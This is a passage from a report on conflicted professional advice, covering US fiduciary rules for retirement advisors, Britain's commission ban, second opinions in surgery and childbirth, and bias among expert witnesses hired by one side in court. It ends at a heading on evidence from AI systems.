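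In 2020 the first Trump administration reinterpreted the old five-part test so that a first rollover recommendation could count as regular advice if it began a continuing relationship. Groom Law Group (2026), which specialises in this area, reports that courts in two cases found this inconsistent with the test. In April 2024 the Biden administration issued a new rule to cover one-time advice. Two federal courts in Texas suspended it that July, before it took effect, and vacated it in March 2026. By then the Labor Department had stopped resisting, and it did not oppose the motion that the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas granted in its *Order and Final Judgment* (2026).

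The US Department of Labor (2026) restored the 1975 test on 18 March, arguing that the 2024 rule had made brokers and insurance agents fiduciaries even when they had no relationship of trust and confidence with the client. The change took effect on 20 April, according to the International Foundation of Employee Benefit Plans' *DOL Vacates 2024 Definition of an Investment Advice Fiduciary* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *401(k) Advisers See Clarity for Now in Fiduciary Rule Rollbacks* (2026) reports that the department also agreed to bring back a 2005 opinion that rollover advice does not normally make someone a fiduciary. In July, the law firm Simpson Thacher noted in *DOL Vacates the 2024 Retirement Security Rule* (2026) that the department still did not intend to write a replacement.

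Brokers are under stricter rules than they were when the 2016 rule appeared. In 2019 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment markets, adopted Regulation Best Interest, requiring brokers to act in a customer's best interest. All 50 states now have a best-interest standard for annuity sales. Opponents of the Labor Department's rules think these standards are enough. Tim Hauser, a former senior official at the department, disagrees. He told Bloomberg Government that insurance agents should not be able to present themselves as investment professionals without ERISA's obligations. The border study can't show who is right, because its sales date from 2013 to 2015 and it compares a fiduciary duty with the old suitability rule. Its figure of 25 basis points is therefore probably too high an estimate of what the duty would add now.

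### Small savers and the alternative to advice

The industry's main objection is that the duty hurts people with little to invest. Liability adds a cost to every sale, and a firm that earns a few hundred dollars from a small account may decide not to serve it. The loss of broker firms in the border counties gives this argument some support.

Egan and colleagues tested whether brokers abandoned small savers after the federal rule, using the minimum investments that annuities require, which range from nothing to $1 million. If brokers had done so, sales of annuities with low minimums should have fallen more than sales of those with high minimums, but they did not. The test could miss some small savers who lost their broker, because wealthy clients can also buy annuities with low minimums and the researchers could not see how much each person invested.

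They also asked how much those savers would have to lose for the rule to do more harm than good. Combined sales of variable and fixed indexed annuities fell by about 5%, and the researchers estimate that people who still bought annuities gained up to 0.3 percentage points a year. If 95 investors in 100 each gain 0.3 points a year, the other five would each have to lose 5.7 points a year to cancel the benefit. Losses that large seem unlikely for most people, though the calculation gives a dollar lost by a poor saver the same weight as a dollar lost by a rich one.

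How much these savers lose depends on what they would do without a broker. Chalmers and Reuter's *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?* (2020) studied this in a retirement plan for employees of Oregon's public universities. Until November 2007, new members could choose a company whose brokers met them in person or one that only gave them a menu of funds. After that, new members could not use the brokers, but they could choose a new company whose default was a target-date fund, which mixes shares and safer assets according to the investor's age.

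The researchers used age, salary, education and department to predict which new members would have wanted a broker. Economists and business professors, for example, rarely wanted one. Of the new members most likely to want a broker, 47.5% put their money in a target-date fund, compared with 28.7% of those least likely to. Clients who had actually taken brokers' conflicted advice earned less after fees, and less for the risk they took, than they would have in these default funds.

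Before the change, though, the menu company's default was a money-market fund, which is safe but earns little. Among members who seemed likely to want a broker, those who used one took noticeably more stock-market risk than those who went without. Over a working life, the extra risk could leave them better off even after high commissions. The broker's advice was poor compared with a target-date fund, but perhaps not compared with a money-market fund. A government worried about small savers could therefore improve the default as well as, or instead of, relaxing the duty on brokers.

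### Britain's ban on commissions

Britain removed the conflict itself through a reform called the Retail Distribution Review. From the end of 2012, investment companies could no longer pay commission to the advisors who recommended their products, and clients had to pay for advice directly. The reform also required advisors to have better qualifications.

The regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published a first assessment two years later. Its *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014) found that sales of products that had paid high commissions fell around the time of the ban, while sales of those that had paid little or no commission rose. Product prices fell by at least the amount of the old commissions. Advice became more expensive for at least some clients, and the FCA could not determine whether the total cost of investing had risen or fallen.

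Advisors also put more emphasis on continuing services. The review counts this as a sign of growing professionalism, but it may also be because advisors can now earn money only from advice. A ban on commissions removes their reason to favour one product over another, but they still have a reason to sell clients more advice than they need.

Small savers were also a concern in Britain, where the regulator's chief executive told a parliamentary committee soon after the ban that people with smaller portfolios were not getting the service they had before (Reichman, *Wheatley*). The 2014 review found little evidence that advice had become much scarcer, though some clients decided it was not worth paying for when they saw the full price for the first time. In *Early indications that reforms of financial advice are working*, the FCA conceded that a small group with less to invest might find it harder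 to get an advisor.

Later figures are fairly reassuring. Jones (2020), in *Progress in adviser market moving at a 'glacial pace' following FCA reviews*, reports that Britain had 35,000 advisors in 2012 and 36,400 in 2019, and that the share of adults who had received financial advice rose from 6% in 2017 to 8%. But some banks and advisors had already left the market in the run-up to the ban, so a count that starts in 2012 may miss part of its effect.

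### What the duty needs to work

Enforcing a fiduciary duty requires someone to sue. A broker can lose money, reputation and clients, and the brokerage firm usually has more money to lose. Proposals to extend the duty to AI advisors therefore place it on the companies that provide them.

The client must also be able to show the harm afterwards. A poor return proves little, because returns depend on the market as well as the advice. But an annuity contract lists its charges and funds, so a lawyer can compare it with a cheaper one that the same broker could have sold on the same day. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that plaintiffs and courts in fiduciary cases refer to these same features. A patient in Zurich who suspects that a filling was unnecessary has a harder case to prove, because the drilling removed much of the evidence.

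The duty can affect advice even when few clients complain. At the insurers' own brokerage firms that Egan and colleagues studied, clients made about one annuity complaint a year for every 500 brokers, yet brokers with the duty still recommended better annuities. Church and Kuang's student advisors also gave better advice when investors could fine them, though few investors did.

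## Second opinions before surgery and childbirth

A second opinion comes while the client can still reject the advice, whereas a fiduciary's client can sue only after the harm. It can also catch an honest mistake, which a duty of loyalty does not address.

The best test of second opinions took place in maternity wards. *Mandatory second opinion to reduce rates of unnecessary caesarean sections* (Althabe, Belizan and colleagues, 2004) reports a trial in 36 hospitals in Argentina, Brazil, Cuba, Guatemala and Mexico. Half were randomly assigned a rule that a doctor who decided on a non-emergency caesarean had to consult another doctor of equal or higher rank before operating. The second doctor applied research-based guidelines and discussed the case, but the first doctor still made the decision. Thirty-four hospitals completed the trial, which covered 149,276 deliveries in the six months before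 the rule began and the six months after.

The researchers had hoped to cut caesareans by 25%. The rate fell by 7.3% relative to the comparison hospitals, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2% to 14.5%, so the true effect could be close to zero. About a quarter of deliveries had been caesareans, so the reduction was roughly two operations per 100 deliveries. Caesareans that doctors decided on during labour fell by 12.6%, while those planned in advance did not fall.

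The consultations themselves changed few decisions. London's *Hospitals with Second Opinion Policy Perform Fewer Cesarean Sections* reports that doctors obtained a second opinion for 88% of the non-emergency caesareans. The consultant agreed 96% of the time, and the first doctor changed the decision in only 2% of cases. If the rate really fell by 7%, most of the fall must have come from doctors not proposing operations they would have had to justify to a colleague. American researchers call this the sentinel effect.

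The rule did no detectable harm. Stillbirths, newborn deaths, maternal deaths and long stays in intensive care changed by similar amounts in both groups of hospitals, though maternal deaths are so rare that even this trial could have missed a small difference. Mothers in the two groups were about equally satisfied.

Among doctors in the hospitals with the rule, 87% thought it feasible in public hospitals and 91% would recommend it there, compared with 41% and 65% for private hospitals. Nearly all the hospitals in the trial were public or non-profit, so it did not test the rule where doctors expected it to be hardest to apply. Private obstetricians may have more to lose from a rule that lets a competitor question their judgment in front of a paying patient.

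### American programmes from the 1970s

American insurers began using second opinions to control surgery in 1972. Some programmes were voluntary and paid for the consultation. Others required a second opinion before certain planned operations, though patients could usually go ahead whatever the second surgeon said.

Eugene McCarthy, who ran a research programme on second opinions at Cornell University and New York Hospital, described 14 years of results at a hearing recorded in the Senate Special Committee on Aging's *Unnecessary Surgery* (1985). In mandatory programmes, the second surgeon did not confirm the need for the operation in 14% to 18% of cases. McCarthy's team followed these patients for up to five years, and between two thirds and almost 80% never had the operation. Multiplying the two ranges suggests that 9% to 14% of all proposed operations were not confirmed and never took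 place. Some of those patients would have backed out anyway, but without a comparison group we can't tell how many.

Voluntary second-opinion programmes attracted only 1% to 3% of eligible patients. In one for car workers in Michigan, second surgeons disagreed with 30% of the recommendations, probably because patients who already had doubts were more likely to use it. Even at that rate, a programme used by 2% of patients would produce a different opinion on only six proposed operations in a thousand. An evaluation of two voluntary trials in Medicare, the federal insurance for older people, found that they reduced surgery by 0.04%. Although few patients used the official scheme, about 20% of Medicare patients facing planned surgery in New York arranged a second opinion themselves.

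The same evaluation examined a mandatory programme in Massachusetts for Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Consultations that changed a decision reduced surgery by only 1.7%, but the inspector general of the federal health department reported total reductions of 9% to 30%. As in the maternity wards, the sentinel effect seems to account for most of the reduction. McCarthy also cited the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, where hysterectomies fell by more than half after a medical committee began monitoring the reasons for them.

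At the hearing, the inspector general wanted mandatory second opinions throughout Medicare and Medicaid. The agency that ran the two programmes preferred to have panels of doctors review patients' charts, and expected this to have the same sentinel effect. The inspector general objected that a panel would never examine the patient and would see only the documents that the first doctor supplied. For some operations, such as fitting a pacemaker, the review also took place after the surgery.

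By then, McCarthy estimated, 15 to 20 million Americans had health insurance with a mandatory second-opinion programme. Most of these programmes later faded, probably in part because the savings became harder to demonstrate. McCarthy had reported savings of $2.63 for each dollar spent, but *Second Surgical Opinion Programs* reports only $1.34 per dollar, based on 5,601 consultations for members of union trust funds and their families. The second surgeon disagreed in 9% of cases, and 62% of those patients had no operation in the next two years, so about one operation was avoided for every 18 consultations. Lindsey and Newhouse (1990) reviewed the research and found that every study lacked a proper control group, a full measure of costs and outcomes, or enough time and scale. They concluded that the programmes' value remained an open question.

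Insurers could also review charts, which is cheaper because the patient does not need another appointment. *Orthopedic surgeons' and neurologists' attitudes towards second opinions* describes how second opinions changed from an insurer's tool for approving surgery into a patient's right. Since 2019, for example, Germany has entitled most people to a free, independent second opinion before certain operations. *Attitude toward second opinions in Germany* lists hysterectomy and tonsil surgery as the first operations covered, and knee replacement and spine surgery among those added later.

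### Why disagreement does not show who was right

Doctors often disagree about whether a patient needs back surgery. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* (Ferreira, Zadro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 12 studies, in which first and second opinions agreed on the need for surgery in 0% to 83% of cases. Second opinions usually favoured less surgery. The number of operations may fall in the short term, but it is unclear whether patients avoid surgery or only postpone it. None of the studies was a randomized trial, and the reviewers rated 11 of the 12 as poor quality.

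*Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* (Jahanzeb, 2026) reports that second opinions changed the diagnosis, treatment or prognosis in 12% to 69% of cancer cases. These patients had chosen to seek another opinion, and doctors disagree more about complicated cases, so the figures do not measure how often cancer doctors disagree in general.

Such figures measure how often two doctors disagree, not how often the first one is wrong. Two of the spine studies came close to treating disagreements as the first doctor's errors when a neurosurgeon giving second opinions classified other surgeons' recommendations as "necessary" or "unnecessary". If two doctors answer a yes-or-no question and each is wrong 10% of the time, exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, and it is equally likely to be either. If the first doctor is wrong 20% of the time and the second 10%, and their errors are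 independent, the second is right in only 69% of their disagreements, despite making half as many mistakes.

The patient usually does not know either error rate. A German specialist interviewed for *Physicians' Perspectives on the Implementation of the Second Opinion Directive in Germany* said that, when opinions differ, "the patient cannot judge who is right". Norman Harberger, an executive whose company required second opinions, told the Senate Special Committee on Aging that about 88% of people avoid the more radical treatment when doctors disagree, and that they may be wrong to do so.

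The American programmes could also correct only mistaken recommendations to operate, because they sent patients to another surgeon after a recommendation to operate but required no check on a recommendation against it. A fall in surgery therefore does not prove that care improved. The Massachusetts evaluation found no significant direct effect on patients' health, which suggests that the avoided operations would have done little good on average. However, it did not measure the health of patients whose doctors, because of the programme, never proposed surgery.

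Other evidence can settle some disagreements between doctors. Jahanzeb describes an American study in which specialists reread the breast scans of 147 patients who had no cancer diagnosis. Of the cancers that doctors then diagnosed, 35% had been missed in the first reading. Written guidelines are a weaker standard, but they do not depend on either doctor's word. At a German cancer centre, 35% of first recommendations did not follow them.

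### The value of an independent opinion

Agreement between two doctors is reassuring only if they would not both make the same mistake. Let p be the chance that each is wrong, and r the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the doctors always err together. Once the first doctor has made a mistake, the chance that the second also makes one is

p + r(1 − p).

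With p = 0.1 and r = 0, this is 10%. With r = 0.6, it is 64%. Multiplying by p gives the chance that both are wrong:

p² + r × p(1 − p).

The table applies this to a yes-or-no question.

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Both doctors right | 81% | 86.4% |
| Doctors disagree | 18% | 7.2% |
| Both doctors wrong | 1% | 6.4% |
| Chance that an answer they agree on is wrong | 1.2% | 6.9% |

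A patient who sees one doctor has a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. If a second, independent doctor agrees, that chance falls to 1.2%, but if the second doctor tends to make the same mistakes as the first, agreement lowers it only to 6.9%. Doctors who make the same mistakes also agree more often, so they may look more reliable to a patient who cannot see why they agree.

Surgeons can share errors because they trained in the same way or work in the same place. McCarthy told the senators that some counties had 600% more operations than the county next door. A patient in a high-surgery county who asks another local surgeon may get the same advice because it is the local custom. Larry Penberthy, a mountain climber from Seattle, testified that he got six opinions on a heart bypass that the first cardiologist had called urgent. By Penberthy's account, five of the six doctors missed two well-developed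 natural arteries that carried blood around the blockages. He warned the senators against asking the first doctor's partner, who may have the same philosophy and stand to gain the same income.

Sharing a specialty can have a similar effect. In an American study of prostate cancer that Jahanzeb cites, urologists recommended surgery to 71% of patients at a first consultation and 91% at a second, even though some had low-risk disease. A Brazilian programme for back pain instead sent patients to an orthopaedic surgeon who did not operate on spines and to a physiatrist (a rehabilitation doctor). Patients saw a board of spine surgeons only if these two disagreed or both favoured surgery.

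A doctor may also disagree and not tell the patient. Dutch researchers interviewed 26 cancer specialists and found that doctors giving second opinions avoided mentioning minor disagreements to protect their relationship with the referring colleague. *Communication about Prognosis during Patient-Initiated Second Opinion Consultations in Advanced Cancer Care*, based on observed consultations, likewise found that the second doctor often supported or justified what the first had said about prognosis. The second doctors may have agreed with the first, or thought that a small difference would confuse the patient.

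Hiding disagreements can do as much damage to a second opinion as the two doctors' tendency to make the same mistakes. Suppose the doctors' errors are independent but the second doctor hides half of all disagreements. The patient then hears agreement 91% of the time, and the first doctor is wrong in 6% of those cases. The Dutch doctors described hiding only minor differences, so the real loss is probably smaller. A second doctor who does not know what the first recommended cannot adjust the advice to match it.

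### How the first advisor responds

The sentinel effect suggests that doctors become more careful when someone may check their advice. In laboratory experiments, though, some advisors became less honest. In *Conflicted advice and second opinions*, Sah and Loewenstein (2015) used a version of their earlier dot-counting task, in which clients see a small part of a grid and guess how many dots the whole grid contains, and advisors earn more if the guess is too high. In the first three experiments, the main advisor knew the answer, and a second advisor, who earned money only if the client's guess was accurate, sometimes gave advice too.

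| Experiment | Second opinion | Main advisor's average overstatement, in dots | Clients who guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 120 | 29% |
| | Free, main advisor does not know | 92 | 47% |
| | Free, main advisor knows | 173 | 49% |
| 2 | None | 112 | 22% |
| | Optional, costs $2 | 173 | 40% |
| | Free | 183 | 44% |
| 3 | Expert, costs 50 cents | 70 | 80% |
| | Expert, costs $3 | 115 | 46% |
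| | Poorly informed, costs 50 cents | 142 | 16% |
| | Poorly informed, costs $3 | 157 | 9% |
| 4 | None, one round | 46 | 23% |
| | Free, one round | 70 | 47% |
| | None, repeat business possible | 37 | 21% |
| | Free, repeat business possible | 31 | 36% |

In the first two experiments, the second advisor could study the whole grid but did not know the answer. Main advisors who knew about this second opinion exaggerated much more, even when they were unsure whether the client would pay for it. Clients still did better with two advisors than with one, because the honest advice outweighed the extra exaggeration.

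The third experiment varied how much the second advisor knew. An expert knew the exact answer, while a poorly informed advisor saw the grid for only ten seconds. Main advisors exaggerated least, by 70 dots, when the expert cost 50 cents. The experiment had no group without a second opinion, so the claim that a cheap expert makes advice more honest than no second opinion rests on a rough comparison with earlier experiments, where the figures were 112 and 120. The same kind of comparison suggests that a poorly informed second opinion can be worse than none, since only 9% to 16% of clients with access to one guessed correctly.

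In the fourth experiment, main advisors did not know the exact answer and could earn $5 for an accurate guess or $8 for one at least 100 too high. A second opinion again increased exaggeration when there was only one round, but not when clients might return for more advice.

Sah and Loewenstein think a second opinion gives advisors an excuse to exaggerate. In the first two experiments, advisors who knew the client would get another opinion for free said they cared more about their own pay and less about helping. In the second, they also rated exaggeration as less unethical. When a cheap expert is available, fear of exposure seems to outweigh the excuse. But even a selfish advisor with no sense of shame might exaggerate less then, because the client would follow the expert anyway.

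Clients were poor at deciding when to pay for a second opinion. They bought one less often when they trusted the main advisor, but the advice given to buyers and non-buyers did not differ significantly. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that the worst arrangement may be a second opinion that is available but unused. The voluntary American programmes fit that description fairly well. The mandatory ones were closer to the cheap expert, because the patient was certain to see a qualified surgeon. The Zurich dentists heard that other dentists might comment online, but did not measurably change their recommendations.

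### Checking a doctor against an AI

A patient can now ask a chatbot about a doctor's recommendation, and Jahanzeb suggests that AI tools may have a role in second opinions on cancer. A chatbot is cheap and immediately available, which could solve the problem of low use of second opinions. It earns no surgical fee and, unlike the Dutch specialists, has no colleague to protect. Its errors may still be correlated with the doctor's, because language models learn from medical writing and can pick up the profession's fashions along with its knowledge. Different models' errors can also be correlated, so asking several chatbots may add less than it seems to.

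How doctors respond will probably depend on what they think of the chatbot, whether or not they are right about it. If the results of the third dot experiment apply here, a doctor who considers the chatbot expert may become more careful, and one who considers it ill-informed may use its involvement as an excuse to be less careful.

Doctors may also take offence. Jarach reports in *Second opinions offend oncologists in two ways* that some of the 26 Dutch specialists felt hurt when a patient they had worked hard to help went elsewhere. Others objected when patients had not told them about seeking a second opinion, and one complained that the other doctor had passed judgment without the medical file. Doctors could make the same complaint about a chatbot that knows only what the patient has typed. But some of the Dutch specialists suggested second opinions themselves to gain trust, and many felt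 that their relationship with the patient was stronger afterwards.

Patients can avoid offending their doctor by keeping the second opinion secret. At least half of those in McCarthy's mandatory programmes asked that their own doctor not be told. A doctor who doesn't know about the second opinion can't use it as an excuse to exaggerate, but also doesn't have the fear of exposure that might have made the advice more honest.

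A hospital or bank that expects its clients to consult an AI can skew its own advice to offset the AI's. In the cheap-talk game from the start of this report, suppose that the right action is 0.40 and the advisor wants 0.52. An accurate and honest AI tells the client 0.40, and the client averages that with the advisor's answer. The advisor can then say 0.64, which brings the average to the 0.52 it wanted.

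The client would do better to follow the human advisor only when the advisor's answer is within, say, 0.05 of the AI's. If the AI is exact, the advisor can then exaggerate by no more than 0.05, but a client who knew the AI was exact would not need the advisor. If the AI is often wrong by 0.10, a limit of 0.05 will reject a lot of honest advice, and a wider limit lets a dishonest advisor exaggerate more.

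An advisor can also exaggerate things the AI cannot check. A surgeon who expects the patient to consult a chatbot might base the recommendation on how a joint felt during the examination instead of a scan the patient could upload. Giving patients their scans and notes would let the AI check more of the advice, but it would still have to rely on the surgeon's account of the examination.

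## Expert witnesses paid by one side in court

A court often hears from two experts who both have a stake in the answer, because each side hires its own. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested whether being hired by one side changes what experts conclude. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same sex offenders from their files, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

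The researchers had first offered the experts free training in two common tools for judging how dangerous an offender is, and in return the experts agreed to come back and score files for $100 each. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised gives a score from 0 to 40 and relies on the assessor's judgment of traits such as lack of remorse. The Static-99 relies mostly on facts such as the offender's age and past convictions. About three weeks later, the experts met a real lawyer, who spent 15 minutes presenting one side's view of the case. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, only four of them guessed the truth.

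On all three main files, prosecution experts gave checklist scores about three points higher on average than defence experts did. The largest difference in the experiment was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference between the sides.

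The researchers also compared every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if each pair had met in court. In 29% of the pairs, the prosecution expert's checklist score was more than six points higher. Ordinary measurement error would produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. A gap of six points can matter a great deal because assessors usually treat a score of 30 as the danger threshold. The gaps on the Static-99 were smaller, probably because scoring it takes less judgment.

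The Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that some experts showed no bias. Those who were biased seem not to have noticed it. When Murrie asked experts who was most vulnerable to bias, those in the public sector named private practitioners, and older experts named younger ones.

### Hired and chosen

Murrie and colleagues assigned the experts to sides at random, so the difference must have come from which side hired them. In real cases, lawyers also choose which experts to hire. Suppose five experts would score an offender at 18, 21, 24, 27 and 30. The prosecution can call the expert who would give a 30 and the defence the one who would give an 18, and the jury will hear a 12-point disagreement even though both experts are honest.

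Field data cannot separate the effect of being hired by one side from the effect of each side choosing experts who already favour it. *When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) describes hearings on whether to detain sex offenders after their sentences, in which the state's experts gave much higher checklist scores than the defence's. Both effects may have contributed to that difference.

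Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death-penalty cases. About two thirds would work for any of the prosecution, the defence or the court. Another 9% would refuse only the prosecution, and nobody would refuse only the defence. That 9% was also the group most opposed to the death penalty.

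An expert hired by one side may reach a fair conclusion and still present the evidence unevenly. In *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, Otzipka and Volbert (2026) had 159 psychologists and psychology students in Germany assess an account of child sexual abuse. Which side hired them did not significantly affect how credible they rated the account, but those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against it than those working for the victim's lawyer. Half the participants had to use a method developed for intelligence analysts, comparing each piece of evidence with each possible explanation in a table, but this did not measurably reduce the bias.

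### Why courts let each side hire an expert

In 1901 the American lawyer Learned Hand, later a famous judge, complained that juries had to choose between experts on the very questions they needed experts to answer. He wanted a neutral board to advise them. Courts in the English-speaking world mostly kept adversarial procedure, in which each side presents its own evidence and challenges the other's before a neutral judge. One reason is that neutral experts also have opinions, so when the relevant science is in dispute, choosing the expert can amount to choosing the winner. The other is that people with something to lose look harder for evidence, and economists have worked out when that helps the judge.

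*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) studies advisors who can hide evidence but not fake it. Suppose a company tested its brakes 20 times and they failed five times. A driver who crashed sues, and the company shows the court only the 15 successes. If the judge knows there were 20 tests, the judge can assume the missing five were failures, and then the company gains nothing by hiding them. But the judge will be misled without knowing how many tests there were.

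If the driver's lawyer also has the test results, the judge does not need to be so shrewd, because the lawyer will produce the five failures and the two sides together will have shown everything. More generally, the judge reaches the right decision if, whenever the judge is about to make a wrong one, at least one side prefers the right one and can prove the facts that support it. It therefore matters that American courts make each side hand over relevant documents before trial, because a lawyer can't produce failed tests without having seen them.

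In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole asked who will look for the evidence in the first place. In a simple version of their model, an investigator can do one search for evidence supporting a claim and another for evidence against it. Each search takes effort worth €1,000 and succeeds 30% of the time. If only one kind of evidence turns up, the court acts on it. If both kinds or neither turn up, the court leaves things as they are. Nobody can see how hard the investigator searched, so pay can depend only on what the court does.

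Suppose the investigator gets a bonus whenever the court acts. One search gives a 30% chance of the bonus. Two searches raise the chance only to 42%, because the second result sometimes cancels out the first. The bonus must be about €8,330 for the extra 12 percentage points to be worth €1,000 of effort. The investigator then earns €3,500 on average for €2,000 of effort. If each search succeeded half the time, a second one would not raise the chance of a bonus at all, so no bonus would be large enough to justify it.

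Two advocates cost less than a lone investigator. Each searches for one kind of evidence and gets a bonus if the court acts on it, which happens 21% of the time when both search. A bonus of about €4,760 is enough to motivate each advocate, and it costs €1,000 per advocate on average. A lone investigator who found both kinds of evidence would also be tempted to hide one, since balanced evidence earns nothing.

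The model leaves out investigators who simply want the right answer, the kind of people that countries with judge-led procedure hope to employ. It also fits lawyers better than expert witnesses, because courts generally forbid experts from taking a fee that depends on the verdict.

### When nobody can check the claims

Neither argument works if the experts offer only opinions, because an opponent then has no document to produce. This is the case in the cheap-talk game, where an advisor with an upward bias of 0.12 can tell the client only whether the truth lies above or below 0.26. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan's *A Model of Expertise* (2001) adds a second advisor to this game. Both advisors know the truth, and the second hears what the first has said.

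If both want the client to act too high, the second adds nothing, because the client can do no better than listen to the less biased of the two. The second advisor has no reason to expose an exaggeration that suits them both. (If the two had to answer separately, the client could simply believe the lower answer, provided that they had not agreed on a story.)

Suppose instead that one advisor wants the action to be 0.12 too high and the other 0.12 too low. The first says only whether the truth is below 0.17, and the second only whether it is above 0.83. The client acts at 0.09 if the first says "below", at 0.91 if the second says "above", and at 0.5 otherwise.

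When the truth is about 0.17, the first advisor wants an action of 0.29, which is equally far from 0.09 and 0.5. When the truth is lower than that, this advisor prefers 0.09 to 0.5 and admits that the truth is low. By symmetry, the second advisor admits that the truth is high when it is above 0.83. The client can believe each admission because it goes against the advisor's own bias.

| Advisors | What the client learns | Client's average squared error |
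|---|---|---|
| One, biased upward | Above or below 0.26 | 0.035 |
| Two, both biased upward | Above or below 0.26 | 0.035 |
| One biased upward, one downward | Below 0.17, above 0.83, or in between | 0.024 |

Krishna and Morgan show that two advisors with opposing biases can fully reveal the truth if the first can reply to the second. But this works only if the client knows both biases and both advisors know the truth, and a jury can rarely be sure of either condition.

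### Adversarial and judge-led procedure in experiments

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began comparing the two procedures in the early 1970s. In an experiment they published with Allan Lind in 1973, law students playing lawyers could buy facts about a case. When the first facts went against a client, that client's lawyer went on to buy more than a neutral investigator did, which is roughly what Dewatripont and Tirole's model would predict. But the weaker side's extra searching made the case look more even to the judge than the facts justified.

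That distortion may sometimes be useful. In an earlier experiment by the same group, some participants already expected the defendant to be guilty. This expectation influenced them less when two opposing advocates presented the evidence than when one neutral person did.

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues (2000) gave one party a damaging secret and measured how often it was revealed. Judge-led questioning uncovered the secret more often than adversarial questioning when the other party had no idea it existed, but less often when the other party had a hint. This fits Milgrom and Roberts's theory, since an opponent can expose only what they have some means of finding.

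The most relevant experiment for expert evidence is Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins's *Competition in the Courtroom* (2009). Students answered maths problems after hearing from two people who knew the answers and had opposite interests. Hearing both sides did not bring weaker maths students up to the level of stronger ones. The gap closed when the experts faced a penalty for lying, faced a risk of having their statements checked, or gave reasons for their answers. But none of these measures made students do as well on hard problems as on easy ones, and parties in court tend to hire experts for hard questions.

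### Cross-examination and admissibility

The American evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore called cross-examination the "greatest legal engine ever invented for the discovery of truth". Experiments with mock jurors suggest that it works when the lawyer understands the science. Jacqueline Austin and Margaret Kovera found in 2015 that cross-examination could teach jurors to notice that a study had no control group. Testimony from an opposing expert may be less effective. In a 2008 experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera, an opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the first expert whether the first expert's study was good or bad, so an honest expert can lose as much credibility as a dishonest one.

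American judges also try to keep bad expert evidence away from the jury. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told federal judges to decide whether an expert's method was reliable before letting the expert testify. It suggested asking whether anyone had tested the method, whether other scientists had reviewed it, how often it gave wrong answers, and whether the field accepted it. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now contains a version of this test. Many courts still left doubts about reliability to the jury (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*), so a 2023 amendment clarified that the side offering the expert must first persuade the judge that the evidence more likely than not meets the test.

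How well the test works depends on the judge who applies it. Sophia Gatowski and colleagues surveyed 400 state judges a few years after *Daubert*. Only 6% showed a clear understanding of falsifiability, and only 4% of error rates. Kovera and Bradley McAuliff gave Florida judges descriptions of a psychological study, some with a serious flaw and some without. The flaws had no detectable effect on whether the judges would admit the study. Both studies are more than 20 years old and judges have had more training since, but an outsider will still find it hard to spot a missing control group in an unfamiliar science.

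Even a judge who applied the test perfectly would probably have admitted both sides' experts in Murrie's experiment. The experts' tools are among the most thoroughly researched in the field, and in research settings two people scoring the same offender on the checklist come within two points of each other 92% of the time. The scores became biased when the experts applied an acceptable method for one side. Rule 702 covers how an expert applies a method, but a judge who sees a score of 27 cannot easily tell that a neutral assessor would have given 24.

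### Experts who answer to the court

Federal judges in the United States may appoint their own experts but rarely do. Joe Cecil and Thomas Willging surveyed them in the early 1990s for the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, and found that about one in five had ever appointed one, and roughly half of those only once. Many said they had never had a case that needed one, or did not want to interfere with how the parties presented their evidence. Others did not know how to find a neutral expert or who would pay, or realised too late that they needed one.

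A court-appointed expert makes the most sense when the same scientific question keeps coming up. In 1996 the judge in charge of thousands of lawsuits over silicone breast implants appointed four scientists to review the research. About two years later, they reported that the research did not show that implants caused the diseases in question. Such a panel would cost far too much for an ordinary lawsuit. A single appointed expert is cheaper, but juries may defer to that expert, and perhaps nobody will look very hard for mistakes.

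In England, the parties usually choose their own experts, but since 1999 the civil procedure rules have put an expert's duty to help the court above any obligation to whoever is paying. Judges can also order the two sides to share one expert. A shared expert removes the conflict of interest, but stating the duty may do little by itself. The American experts in Murrie's experiment already had professional codes that required impartiality, and most presumably thought they were following them.

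Some Australian courts have opposing experts testify together, a practice lawyers call hot-tubbing. The experts first meet without the lawyers and write down where they agree and disagree. They then sit side by side in court, answer the same questions and question each other. This gives the judge something close to the rebuttals in Krishna and Morgan's model, and a colleague is more likely than a lawyer to spot a weak argument. If two psychologists disagree by six points, the judge can ask them to go through the checklist item by item.

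Judges tend to like the method. In a study that Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal published in 2005, most of its members thought the method made expert evidence easier to compare. Their satisfaction does not show that they reached better decisions. A confident expert may also dominate a hesitant one who is right.

Christopher Robertson, who ran the online version of the coin-jar experiment, has proposed keeping experts ignorant of who hired them. An intermediary would choose the expert, who would write an opinion without knowing which side had asked for it. This would prevent experts from being influenced by who hired them and lawyers from choosing sympathetic experts. A side could still request several opinions and use only the one it liked, so it would have to disclose how many it had requested. Lawyers have some reason to accept the idea, because mock jurors in an experiment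 by Robertson and David Yokum found such experts more credible.

### Evidence from an AI system

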